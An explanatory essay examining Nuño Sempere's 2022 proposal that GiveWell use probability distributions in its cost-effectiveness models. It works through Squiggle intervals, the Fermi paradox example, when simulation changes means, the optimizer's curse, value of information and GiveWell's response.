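# Nuño Sempere's case for probability distributions over point estimates in impact models

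## The proposal to GiveWell and its claim to simplicity

A cost-effectiveness analysis is a model that estimates how much good a programme does per unit of money. Charity evaluators use these models to compare programmes such as mosquito nets and deworming tablets, but they are unsure of nearly every input, including how many people will sleep under the nets, how many of them would have died without one, and how to weigh a life saved against a rise in income. A modeller can enter each input as a point estimate, which is a single number, or as a distribution, which describes how probable each possible value is. Point estimates produce a single number as the result, while distributions produce another distribution, which shows a reader both the average and how far off it might be.

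GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, publishes its models as spreadsheets of point estimates. In September 2022 it invited outsiders to critique them. Arjmand (2022), in *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses*, called cost-effectiveness "the single most important input" in GiveWell's choice of programmes. GiveWell offered $20,000 for the best entry, asked for critiques that would change a programme's estimate by roughly 10% or more, and excluded suggestions about presentation that would not affect its conclusions.

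Nine days after the announcement, on 15 September, Nuño Sempere entered the contest with a short blog post, *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact*. Sempere then worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting and dates from 2019, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The post opens with "$294 per doubling of consumption", a point estimate that Sempere derived from GiveWell's spreadsheet, and presents a distribution as the better way to state the same estimate. Others had asked for this before, and Sempere lists four earlier pieces on uncertainty in GiveWell's models and calls the change low-hanging fruit.

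Sempere gives four arguments for using distributions. They may change the bottom line, as they did when *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* used them to estimate whether humanity is alone in the galaxy. They would let GiveWell calculate the value of information, the expected gain from learning more before deciding, because the chance that a new charity will overtake the current favourites depends on how wide the estimate for each charity is. GiveWell could also try to correct for the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to rank first partly because that estimate is too high. Finally, the method is simpler, because human knowledge of impact is itself "uncertain, probabilistic, and distributional", and a model with the same shape should need fewer workarounds.

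Sempere says GiveWell could use any language that can handle probabilities, such as R, Python, Turing.jl or Stata, and also suggests Squiggle, which QURI develops. Sempere says GiveWell should do the work in-house, because an outsider would need constant access to its staff's knowledge and intuitions. It could start the next year with one top charity and publish the distribution alongside the usual estimate. The post doesn't recalculate any of GiveWell's programmes, so it doesn't show whether any estimate would change by the contest's 10%.

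### Intervals in Squiggle

Squiggle is a free programming language for estimates whose values can be probability distributions. In *Squiggle Overview (2020)*, QURI said the language's first purpose was to help people write down distributions and functions based on judgement. QURI thought existing tools either assumed data or accepted judgements only as single points. Squiggle's developers released an early-access version in 2022 and warned that it probably contained mathematical bugs.

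A small model of malaria nets shows how the proposal works. The value of 116 in the model is the number of units GiveWell assigns to averting the death of a child under five, where one unit is a doubling of consumption for one year. It comes from GiveWell's spreadsheet *Long-lasting insecticide-treated net (LLIN) distributions*, which covers the nets that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays for. The interval in the model is only illustrative.

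```
deaths_averted = 24 to 96
value_per_death = 116
total_value = deaths_averted * value_per_death
```

"24 to 96" is a 90% interval, meaning the modeller thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 24 and a 5% chance that it is above 96. Squiggle runs the model by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for the number of deaths from the distribution, multiplies it by 116 and stores the answer. It does this a thousand times by default in the 2022 version, and the stored answers form the output distribution.

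Two numbers do not fix a distribution, so Squiggle has to supply a shape. For two positive numbers it uses the lognormal, a right-skewed distribution of positive values whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve. For an interval from a to b, three short formulas describe it:

- median = √(ab)
- sigma = ln(b/a) / 3.29
- mean = median × exp(sigma² / 2)

The median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty* uses this relation to judge whether a lognormal suits a published interval. Sigma measures the spread on the logarithmic scale, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve. The mean, or expected value, is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. The long right tail pulls it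 above the median. A commenter on the forum post *Making better estimates with scarce information* gives the formula for the mean and points out that using the median instead underestimates the expected value.

A 90% interval of 24 to 96 deaths has a median of 48, a sigma of 0.42 and a mean of 52.5. The total value therefore has a median of 5,568 units, a mean of about 6,085 and a 90% interval from 2,784 to 11,136. GiveWell's point estimates for the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), 52 deaths and 6,070 units, are nearly the same as these means, and the distribution adds the spread. But the match depends on reading GiveWell's 52 as a mean. Someone who took it for the median and built an interval of the same relative width around it would, with no new evidence about nets, get a mean of 57 deaths, which is 9% higher.

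The distribution's shape matters far more when the interval is wide. Squiggle's documentation page *Distribution Creation* (2022) includes the example "1 to 10000", which has a median of 100 and a mean of about 5,000, so nearly all of the expected value comes from a tail that the modeller never described.

### Age brackets and a function of age

Sempere gives one worked example of this simplicity, in a footnote. GiveWell sorts net recipients into age brackets about five years wide, treats every life within a bracket as equally valuable, and estimates what share of recipients falls into each. Sempere finds this "complicated and clunky" and would define continuous functions of age instead. For example, the value of a life at age t could be the life expectancy of someone that age.

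For children under five in the DRC, GiveWell starts from the 11.9 deaths per 1,000 child-years that it would expect without nets and multiplies by seven factors: 0.17 for the fall in mortality in trials, 0.97 for old nets still in use, 0.90 for the share of nets that people use, 0.95 for doubts about the trials, 0.95 for doubts about whether their results apply elsewhere, 1.80 because malaria causes a larger share of deaths in the DRC than in the trials, and 0.95 for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. The product is 2.7 deaths averted per 1,000 child-years. The nets provide 19,226 child-years of cover, which gives 52 deaths averted. GiveWell values averting each death at 116 units for children under five and 73 for anyone older. It uses the narrower age brackets, 5–9 and 10–14, to estimate later income, not deaths.

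A flat value within the wide age bracket causes little distortion. If life expectancy is 50, a newborn has 50 years to gain and a four-year-old 46, a difference of 8%. Mortality varies much more with age. GiveWell notes in *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* that under-five deaths from malaria and similar causes fall mostly in the first year or two of life. But GiveWell's death rate is an average over ages 1 to 59 months, so it already includes the early peak. The total stays right as long as nets cut mortality by the same proportion at each age and cover infants as well as they cover older children.

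Sempere came close to the same view two weeks later. In a second contest entry, *Use a less coarse analysis of AMF beneficiary age and consider counterfactual deaths* (2022), Sempere calls the width of the bracket "kind of a nitpick" and considers another omission more important: a child whom a net saves from malaria may still die of something else before the age of five. As a quick fix, Sempere proposes multiplying the deaths averted by one minus a hundredth of the current death rate, and reports that this makes a difference of 2.5% in the DRC and 22.5% in Chad. With the rates in GiveWell's spreadsheet, 7.7 and 18.4 deaths per 1,000 child-years, the same formula gives 7.7% and 18.4%. The divisor also looks wrong, because dividing a rate per 1,000 by 100 assumes ten years of exposure to other causes of death, and no child in the bracket has more than five years left in it. Five years would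 give about 4% and 9%. Sempere then roughly halves the adjustment, because the trials behind GiveWell's 0.17 measured deaths from all causes, though for two years at most.

Whatever its right size, this correction adds one factor to one row of a spreadsheet. GiveWell could also divide recipients more finely by age, using five rows instead of one. Neither change requires distributions. Age varies among recipients, which is different from being uncertain about a quantity. The footnote's argument supports using functions of age, which can return point estimates.

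In October 2022 Sempere sketched a possible continuous version in Squiggle. The central function takes the number of recipients, a distribution of their ages and a rule for the benefit to a person of a given age. It draws an age for each recipient, applies the rule and adds up the results. In the first trial run, the benefit is life expectancy minus age. Sempere concedes that this amounts to creating people from nothing at various ages and guaranteeing them a full life.

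The later version replaces that rule with one that gives no benefit to anyone over five. For a younger child, the model takes a yearly risk of death of 1% to 7% and halves it to represent the intervention. It then calculates the chance of reaching age five with and without the intervention, and multiplies the difference by the years of life remaining. At the median inputs (a yearly risk of 2.6% and a life expectancy of 49), a newborn gains 3.0 years and a four-year-old 0.6. Adding uncertainty about the number of recipients takes little computation, since the program can compute the answer for 1,000 people and scale it. Scaling doesn't work for uncertainty about the population's ages, so Sempere supplies nine possible age distributions, from "2 to 40" to "10 to 60", and mixes the results.

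Sempere deliberately stopped there because the next step required research into mortality at each age, and offered the code as a template that did not match any actual programme. Differences in mortality by age had prompted the exercise, yet the sketch uses the same yearly risk for a newborn as for a four-year-old. The newborn gains more almost entirely because the model assumes it is protected for five years, whereas GiveWell assumes that a net gives about two years of effective cover.

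The population shapes are lognormals, and the formulas above imply that three of the nine put 22% to 26% of the population under five, three put exactly 5% there, and three put less than 0.2% there, which leaves almost no under-fives for the nets to save. GiveWell's figures for the places where AMF works run from 14% to 20%. A lognormal also thins out towards zero, so it undercounts infants in their first year, who are most at risk. In the shape "2 to 40", they make up only about 3% of the under-fives, compared with a fifth if ages were evenly spread. The archived code has ten younger shapes instead of nine, with 9% to 46% of people under five. Later research can repair faults in a template, but this one replaces an arbitrary bracket that was at least based on population data with an arbitrary curve.

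### Counting the assumptions

Parsimony usually means making fewer assumptions, and distributions require more of them than point estimates do. Ten numbers enter the last steps of GiveWell's estimate for the DRC: the death rate, the seven factors, the child-years and the value of a death averted. Expressing them as distributions takes at least twenty numbers, two for each interval, and a choice of shape for each of the ten. The modeller must also decide which inputs move together. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, and ignoring correlation amounts to setting all 45 correlations to zero, which is sometimes clearly wrong. GiveWell uses the same trial result, 0.17, for all seven places in the spreadsheet, so if it is too high for Togo, it is too high for Chad. Drawing it separately for each place would exaggerate the uncertainty about which place is more cost-effective.

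The additional numbers are also harder to supply. Few people have practice stating a 5th percentile, and QURI warns Squiggle users without calibration training that they are likely to be overconfident. *Making better estimates with scarce information* includes the related argument that point estimates are easier to form and more transparent when evidence is thin.

Sempere means something different by simplicity, and his sense has some merit. Squiggle treats a plain number as a distribution with all of its probability on one value. On that view, using ten point estimates means claiming certainty about ten values, which nobody at GiveWell would defend, and the intervals only record doubts that the staff already have. GiveWell can answer that it intends its numbers as averages and claims no certainty. Sempere's argument is stronger for the two factors of 0.95, which GiveWell applies by hand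 because it does not fully trust the trials. One could derive a discount of this kind by combining a distribution for the trial result with a distribution for what was plausible before the trials. That would replace an ad hoc device with a general rule, but GiveWell would have to defend the earlier distribution. Squiggle did not support Bayesian inference in 2022, so GiveWell would have needed one of the other languages on Sempere's list to combine the distributions.

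Squiggle's notation does keep the visible part of a model short, because "24 to 96" sets two numbers and a distribution's shape in one line. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter criticised a comparison of one such line with fifteen lines of Python. The commenter pointed out that three of the fifteen were imports that a program needs only once, that others were unnecessary, and that anyone who used such intervals often would put the rest into a function. The commenter's larger complaint was that "to" handles only a special case. In the 2022 version, it accepted only 5th and 95th percentiles, and it chose a lognormal distribution if both numbers were positive and a normal one otherwise. A modeller who wanted 10th and 90th percentiles, or a normal distribution between two positive numbers, had to write something else. If the program calculated the two numbers, the modeller could get a different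 shape from the one intended.

The QURI contractor who had made the comparison conceded most of this, agreeing that experienced programmers could supply the missing lines themselves and that the benefit was mainly for casual users. A colleague added that other percentiles were on the to-do list, and Squiggle has since added them. According to a later documentation page, Squiggle's *Dist*, the normal and lognormal functions now accept the 10th and 90th or the 25th and 75th percentiles, while "to" always gives a lognormal and rejects values of zero or less. This means "to" no longer silently switches between shapes, but it also has fewer uses than before. According to *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell later planned to record the 25th and 75th percentiles for its key inputs. "To" would not fit those, so a Squiggle user has to write the longer form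 and name the shape.

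## When distributions change an estimate and when they do not

Sempere's first argument, that distributions may change the result, rests mainly on an example from astronomy, the Fermi paradox. A galaxy with so many stars would be expected to contain many civilizations, yet we see no sign of any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) attribute this conflict to point estimates in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*.

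### The empty galaxy

Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises around a star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The midpoint of each range is 0.1, so the point estimates multiply to one in a billion. That gives an expected 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

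The expected number of civilizations is 100 in both versions, but the random draws have a median of only about 9 and exceed 100 in about 18% of cases. A minority of crowded galaxies, with up to 51,200 civilizations each, keeps the average at 100. Because the point estimate leaves out this spread, using it to calculate the chance of an empty galaxy gives an answer that is wrong by 42 orders of magnitude.

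The full calculation uses the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. For six of them, Sandberg and colleagues set lower and upper limits and treated every order of magnitude in between as equally probable. The mean of such a distribution from a to b is (b − a) / ln(b/a), which gives the right-hand column below.

| Factor | Range | Mean |
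|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 21.5 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.39 |
| Habitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 | 0.39 |
| Fraction of habitable planets with life | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Fraction of those with intelligent life | 0.001 to 1 | 0.145 |
| Fraction of civilizations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 | 0.215 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion | 543 million |

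Multiplying the seven means gives about 28 million civilizations, close to the mean of 27 million from the paper's simulation, so a spreadsheet of point estimates would have given about the same average. It would not have shown the median, 0.32, or the 52% probability that the expected number is below one. The lack of any sign of other civilizations raises that probability to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which evidence is used. Failed radio searches of nearby stars raise it only slightly, but the absence of interstellar settlement raises it a great deal.

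Most of the 52% comes from the fourth row. Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life forms on a habitable planet a lognormal distribution with a median of one event per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They justify this width on chemical grounds. If the first self-copying molecules had to assemble by random search, the waiting time would grow exponentially with the molecules' size, which is unknown. In practice, the distribution makes it about equally likely that life forms on nearly every habitable planet or on almost none. The possibility that it forms on almost none contributes about 47 percentage points, and the other six factors contribute about 5.

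The result was weaker in Sempere's partial replication in *Simple estimation examples in Squiggle*, which replaced the distribution for the fourth factor with a fixed value of 1. Sempere made this change partly because the original distribution caused numerical errors and partly because others had questioned it. The chance of less than one expected civilization fell to roughly 10%, with a median of about 3,200 civilizations. Sempere concludes that the paradox is still somewhat dissolved, "though to a lesser extent". Sandberg and colleagues also used a second method that relied less on their own judgement, drawing each factor from other researchers' published estimates, and found a 30% chance of less than one civilization.

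The example is sound, but it concerns a different kind of question from GiveWell's. The paradox depends on whether the number of civilizations is zero, and an average is almost no help in judging that. GiveWell wants to know how much good a dollar does on average. Stan Pinsent, who wrote *Making better estimates with scarce information*, drew this distinction in reply to a comment and thought a point estimate relatively more useful for GiveWell. In *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, notes from a class at a summer camp, Sempere gives the paradox as the reason for multiplying distributions instead of point estimates, but multiplication is the operation where using distributions is least likely to change the average.

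### Products

For any two uncertain quantities X and Y:

mean(X × Y) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + covariance(X, Y)

The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they are independent. So if the inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, however wide or lopsided the distributions are. The same is true for any number of independent inputs.

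Another of Sempere's examples in *Simple estimation examples in Squiggle* uses three 90% intervals to estimate the yearly probability that a nuclear weapon hits London. The intervals are 0.005 to 0.05 for a direct confrontation between Russia and NATO, 0.01 to 0.2 for the use of nuclear weapons in Europe if there is a confrontation, and 0.05 to 0.3 for their use on London if they are used in Europe. Sempere simulated the model and reported a mean of about 0.02% a year.

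Multiplying the three means gives this number without a simulation. By the lognormal formulas given earlier, the means are 0.0202, 0.0677 and 0.142, and their product is 0.019%. The medians are 0.0158, 0.0447 and 0.122, and their product is 0.009%. A modeller who typed the medians into a spreadsheet would get a result too low by a factor of more than two, and might blame point estimates in general instead of the use of medians. The difference could matter to someone deciding whether to leave the city. Sempere converts the risk into expected hours of life lost, and with a remaining life expectancy of 40 to 60 years, the means imply a loss of about seven hours for each month in London and the medians about three.

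GiveWell's estimate of 52 deaths averted in the DRC is also a product of its inputs. If those inputs are independent and GiveWell's figures for them are means, replacing the figures with distributions would still give a mean of 52.

### Division and other nonlinear steps

The rule does not hold for division, because when Y is positive and uncertain, the mean of 1/Y is larger than 1 divided by the mean of Y. Pinsent's post gives the size of the error for lognormal distributions. When the upper end of the 90% interval is 1.2 times the lower end, dividing by the mean gives a result 0.3% too low. The result is 4.3% too low at a ratio of 2 and 39% too low at a ratio of 10.

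Charity evaluators face this problem when they express results as a cost per unit of benefit. Suppose doubling someone's consumption for a year costs $100 to $900. The mean of that distribution is about $375, which suggests that $1,000 buys 2.7 doublings. But the mean number of doublings per $1,000 is 4.2, which corresponds to $240 each. The high possible costs pull up the average cost, but they do little to lower the average number of doublings, because a fixed donation can't buy fewer than zero.

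Lorenzo Buonanno gives a starker example in *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*. A programme costs $10,000 and will save 1, 100 or 199 lives with equal probability. It saves 100 lives on average, at $100 each. A modeller who enters the three outcomes in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for distributions, and asks for the mean cost per life gets about $3,400. That figure is misleading, and the $100 from an ordinary spreadsheet is the useful one. Buonanno found the same problem in published models, where the two methods gave 54 against 31 in one case and 19 against 12 in another. In a third, Sempere's own review of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, the correction changed a result by an order of magnitude.

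If a programme has any chance of doing nothing, its mean cost per unit of benefit is infinite or undefined, as Joshua Blake notes in a comment on a later forum post, *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*. The usual remedy is to state benefit per dollar. A commenter who checked GiveWell's model of the charity Deworm the World reported that it already calculates value per fixed amount spent. Sempere's "$294 per doubling of consumption" is instead a cost per unit of benefit, so a distribution in those units would need careful reading.

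Benefit per dollar is hard to summarize when the cost is very uncertain. In another of Buonanno's examples, an intervention always saves one life and costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990. A donor who spends $6,000 repeating it at its true cost saves 600, 6 or 3 lives, which averages to 203 lives, or about $30 per life. A donor who instead commits to many such interventions and pays the full cost of each spends $1,000 per life. Buonanno at first recommended dividing mean cost by mean effect in general, then accepted that for a fixed budget the mean of effect divided by cost is usually right. Michael St Jules, commenting on the later post, warns against that measure too, because low-cost scenarios can make a project look good even if its expected effect is negative.

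Curved relationships have a similar effect. GiveWell counts doublings of consumption, which is a logarithmic scale. If a programme is equally likely to raise someone's consumption by 0% or 100%, it produces half a doubling on average. Entering the mean increase of 50% gives 0.58 doublings, which is 17% too high. The Drake calculation includes an extreme case, because the fraction of planets with life approaches 1 as life forms faster and can't exceed it. The mean rate is so high that using it gives a fraction of 1 instead of 0.5, which doubles the expected number of civilizations.

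Using a distribution can also change the estimate when a model uses the same uncertain input several times. If patients' yearly chance of survival is equally likely to be 85% or 95%, the mean is 90%, and ten years at 90% leaves 35% of patients alive. Averaging the ten-year survival rates for 85% and 95% gives 40%. Models that follow patients through successive stages of a disease reuse inputs this way, so health economists have a stronger reason to simulate than GiveWell has for a chain of different factors.

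### Correlated inputs and multiplied ranges

Correlation between inputs can change the mean even in a model that only multiplies them. In the London model, someone who underestimates the hostility between Russia and NATO will probably underestimate all three probabilities. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair, the mean rises from 0.019% to about 0.04%. Sempere's three lines of Squiggle omit this correlation, as the spreadsheet does, because Squiggle samples separately defined inputs independently.

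Some analysts avoid simulation by multiplying the low ends of the input ranges together, then the high ends. For London this gives 0.00025% to 0.3%, a factor of 1,200. If the inputs are independent, the actual 90% interval is about 0.001% to 0.07%, a factor of 65, because three independent inputs are seldom all at their extremes together. Under the model's assumptions, the chance that the yearly risk exceeds 0.3% is about 1 in 380, but a reader who mistook the wider range for a 90% interval would think it was 1 in 20.

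GiveWell used this method in its assessment of StrongMinds, a charity that provides group therapy for depression. It gave a best guess, a pessimistic value and an optimistic value for each adjustment, such as a factor of 80% (70% to 90%) for patients who tell interviewers what they want to hear. It then combined all the pessimistic values, and separately all the optimistic ones. If one reads those bounds as 90% intervals and fits distributions to them, GiveWell's range is 1.7 times too wide for the effect on one patient and 2.8 times too wide by the final comparison with other charities. The error grows with the number of inputs. The means hardly differ, but most of GiveWell's final range covers outcomes that the distributions place in the top 5%.

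The shortcut would be correct if all the inputs rose and fell together, and real inputs are often partly correlated. In a comment on Pinsent's post, Vasco Grilo suggests another defence, that the extra width can roughly account for structural uncertainty, or doubt about whether the model has the right form. That may make the range a better reflection of the overall uncertainty, but its width then depends on how many rows the spreadsheet happens to have.

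### The effect on GiveWell's models

Before Sempere's post, Sam Nolan, then working on Squiggle at QURI, had converted GiveWell's simplest model to probability distributions. The model covers GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Nolan reports a mean cost of $468.93 per doubling of consumption, with a 95% interval from $130.56 to $1,185.44. Because this is a cost per benefit, its mean overstates what a donor should expect to pay. For a lognormal of that width, the mean benefit per dollar corresponds to about $340 per doubling.

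Nolan also found an 11% change, enough to meet the contest's threshold, by correcting an inconsistency in GiveWell's assumptions rather than by using distributions. GiveWell values each doubling of consumption equally in its main calculation, but assumes in its discount rate that a second doubling is worth less than the first. Applying the discount rate's assumption throughout lowered the mean cost to $415.87. GiveWell could have made the same correction in a spreadsheet, and one commenter doubted that the evidence behind it, from Britain, applied to much poorer countries.

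The broadest test came in October 2022, when Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao entered the contest with Squiggle versions of GiveWell's models for five charities, after about 300 hours of work. They gave every input a distribution with GiveWell's figure as its mean, generally a beta distribution for proportions (which keeps them between 0 and 1) and a lognormal for other quantities. In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Tanae Rao calls the resulting changes in the final means "very slight" and concedes that they may not justify the effort. Rao instead argues for distributions because they might change how the charities rank.

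Nolan and colleagues explain the small shifts by saying that calculating with means is exact only when a model is linear. This is slightly too strict, because calculating with means is also exact for a product of independent inputs, which is not linear. This exception helps explain why the shifts were small, since much of GiveWell's arithmetic is multiplication, and the steps where using means is inexact involve fairly narrow uncertainties.

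The result is good evidence about GiveWell's arithmetic but weaker evidence about its inputs. Nolan and colleagues fixed each input's mean at GiveWell's number, which assumes that GiveWell's numbers were means. If its staff sometimes wrote down a most likely value or a median, the true means would differ more from GiveWell's estimates. Nolan and colleagues also admit to an "aesthetic bias". When a distribution had a very long tail or a substantial chance of a negative value, they assumed that they had made a mistake and altered it. Large changes in the mean would come from long tails, so this procedure favoured small changes. None of the five charities was a deworming programme, the case where Sempere had suggested the estimate might change.

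Pinsent and Grilo both treat simulation as a tool for particular cases. Pinsent considers point estimates adequate for a short calculation if the 90% intervals span less than a factor of two, or if the calculation doesn't divide by an unknown and nobody needs the shape of the result's distribution. For work that faces public scrutiny, Pinsent would use the more complex method only where it makes a significant difference. Pinsent was also wary of inventing distributions for charities that GiveWell knows a lot about. Grilo replied that people familiar with GiveWell's models could come up with reasonable distributions, but conceded that this "may well not be worth the effort".

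Grilo has since mostly given up Monte Carlo simulation. If only the expected value matters, a modeller can enter the mean of each input. Where the model divides by an uncertain quantity Y, the modeller can calculate the mean of 1/Y once and multiply by it, and only this step might need simulation. Spread still affects the average when a modeller combines several studies and gives the more precise ones more weight. To judge how far new evidence might move an estimate, Grilo prefers to vary the point estimates one at a time, because a wide distribution does not show whether further research would change the answer.

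## Choosing between charities, and GiveWell's reply

Sempere's arguments about the optimizer's curse and the value of information depend on the spread of each estimate, so they would hold even if replacing point estimates with distributions left every average unchanged.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an evaluator compares three equally good charities using estimates whose errors average zero, then funds the one with the highest estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, that estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. The excess rises to 1.5 standard deviations with ten charities and 2 with thirty.

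The problem is smaller when the charities differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting the 2006 paper in which they named the curse, consider three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the evaluator picks the best option 73% of the time, and the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

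*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the optimizer's curse is general. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

The Bayesian remedy starts from a prior, a distribution for how good such charities usually are, and pulls each estimate towards the prior's mean. Less reliable estimates move further. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate has a normal error with standard deviation e:

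corrected estimate = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, in units of good per dollar. Charity A has an estimate of 20 with an error of 10, and charity B has an estimate of 12 with an error of 3. The weight on A's estimate is 25/125, or 0.2, so it shrinks from 20 to 8. The weight on B's estimate is 25/34, or about 0.74, so it shrinks from 12 to about 10.1. B now ranks above A, although there is about a one in three chance that A is the better charity. If the errors had been equal, both estimates would have shrunk in the same proportion and kept their order.

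A lognormal prior with the same mean and standard deviation gives about 7.3 and 9.7, so the reversal doesn't require a normal prior. But A stays ahead if the prior's standard deviation is above 8.4 or if its mean is above 9.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that when the prior is right, ranking by corrected estimates removes the average disappointment and leads to better choices. This is not guaranteed when the prior is wrong. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), 10,000 simulated experiments with a correct prior gave unbiased corrected estimates however strict the selection was, while the uncorrected estimates were biased.

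Sempere acknowledges that the correction needs a prior. As a shortcut, *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact* suggests guessing the distribution of cost-effectiveness across all the charities GiveWell has considered. A former GiveWell analyst doubts that this can work. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a post on the website Coverage Critic, the analyst argues that the method suits organisations with many past estimates and precise measurements of how the same activities turned out. Charities rarely have such records, and the analyst writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

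This is a good reason to distrust any particular correction, but it doesn't justify leaving the estimates uncorrected. That gives the same ranking as an infinitely wide prior, under which a charity a thousand times better than cash transfers is as plausible as one twice as good. Nobody at GiveWell believes that, so even a crude prior is probably an improvement.

Sempere suggests that the curse may already have affected GiveWell's estimate for deworming. In 2022 GiveWell expected to lower that estimate by 10% to 30%, and thought that if it had done so in 2019, it would have sent elsewhere $2 million to $8 million of the $55 million it had since directed to deworming. According to GiveWell, the change followed a critique by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, which argued that the benefits fade over time instead of staying constant. Because this fault is in the form of the model,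 a distribution around a constant benefit would not have revealed it, though a sceptical prior might have softened its effect.

### Value of information

Suppose a well-studied charity produces 8 units of good per dollar, and a new one has a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. On the averages alone, the known charity wins and there is no reason to investigate. But the new charity has a 23% chance of being better, and in those cases it is better by 2.3 units on average. A donor who could learn its true value before choosing would gain about 0.52 units per dollar. The general formula is:

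value of perfect information = s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], where z = (known value − mean) / s

Here s is the new charity's standard deviation, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z. With $10 million to give, the donor could spend up to about $600,000 on finding out and still come out ahead.

The value of perfect information is sensitive to the spread, falling to 0.06 with a standard deviation of 2 and rising to 1.9 with one of 8. Real research gives imperfect information, so a study with an error of 4 would be worth about 0.21, or 40% of the value of perfect information. Sempere notes that the calculation also requires the expected reduction in spread from more investigation and the yearly funding at stake.

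GiveWell does pay for information. In March 2025 it recommended $408,142 to monitor malaria cases and the durability of nets after a campaign in Ondo, Nigeria, partly because the results would feed into its cost-effectiveness model, according to its *Malaria Consortium* grant page. Three months earlier it had recommended a $96 million grant for nets, according to its *Against Malaria Foundation* grant page. The monitoring would justify its cost if it raised the value of one such grant by 0.4%. A formal calculation adds little when research is this cheap compared with the grants it informs, but it would help more with a large trial or a choice between several studies.

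### Haber's rule and Rao's ranking

GiveWell received 49 entries and announced the contest's results in December 2022. It awarded two first prizes of $20,000 each. One went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present for a critique of its water-treatment model, the other to Noah Haber for *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*. The eight honourable mentions, worth $5,000 each, included Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao's Squiggle models and a review by Alex Bates that Sempere had listed as earlier work. Sempere's post was not among the ten named winners.

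Haber argued that ranking programmes by best guesses favours uncertain ones, which lowers the value of the portfolio even for a funder who is indifferent to risk. Haber proposed running simulations and choosing by a low point in each programme's distribution, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell praised the clear link between uncertainty and ranking. It conceded that it made only ad hoc adjustments and had no rule for penalising uncertain programmes.

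A percentile rule and the Bayesian correction both penalise spread, but they can rank charities differently. In the example above, the 20th percentiles of the uncorrected estimates are 11.6 for A and 9.5 for B, so A still ranks first under Haber's rule. The order reverses only below about the 13th percentile. If the estimates are already corrected, applying the rule can make the choice worse. For example, a charity with a corrected mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 has a 20th percentile of 5.8, while one with a corrected mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 20th percentile of 7.3, so the rule favours the second charity even though it does less good on average.

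Haber's demonstration also assumed that programmes' true values follow a normal distribution centred on cash transfers. A commenter on the draft objected that real values probably have a long right tail, so the best programmes may be too far ahead of the rest for errors to change the ranking often. Haber replied that the normal distribution was meant to simplify the explanation and that the proposed method did not require it.

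In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Rao applied the Bayesian correction to GiveWell's charities, using the distributions from the team's contest entry. The prior was normal, with a mean of 0.01 units of value per dollar and a standard deviation of 0.005. New Incentives, which pays Nigerian families to vaccinate their infants, fell from second to fourth among the top charities. With a quarter of the estimated spread, it fell only to third, and with an eighth, it stayed second.

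Rao called the method rough, doubted that either the prior or the estimates were normal, and averaged each charity over all the regions where it works. The prior is also very sceptical, centring on roughly three times GiveWell's cash-transfer benchmark of about 0.003 units per dollar. In December 2024 GiveWell required its top charities to reach eight times cash, which is about three standard deviations above that centre. The re-ranking shows that spread can affect rankings at plausible levels of uncertainty, but a less sceptical prior might not change New Incentives' rank. Rao has since added a note to the post withdrawing endorsement of some of its arguments, without specifying which.

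### GiveWell's reply

GiveWell replied at length in December 2023, in a document by Adam Salisbury, a senior research associate. GiveWell accepted that the optimizer's curse is real and that the remedy is to combine noisy data with a prior, but argued that it mostly does this already by adjusting the inputs to its models.

GiveWell makes its largest adjustment for deworming. A long-running trial found that treating children raised their adult income by 10%, and GiveWell cuts this effect by 87%, to about 1.3%. No other study has replicated the result, and it seems too large given the smaller effects on schooling. GiveWell keeps 74% of the measured effect for vitamin A supplements and nearly all of the measured effect for preventive malaria medicine, which had better trials.

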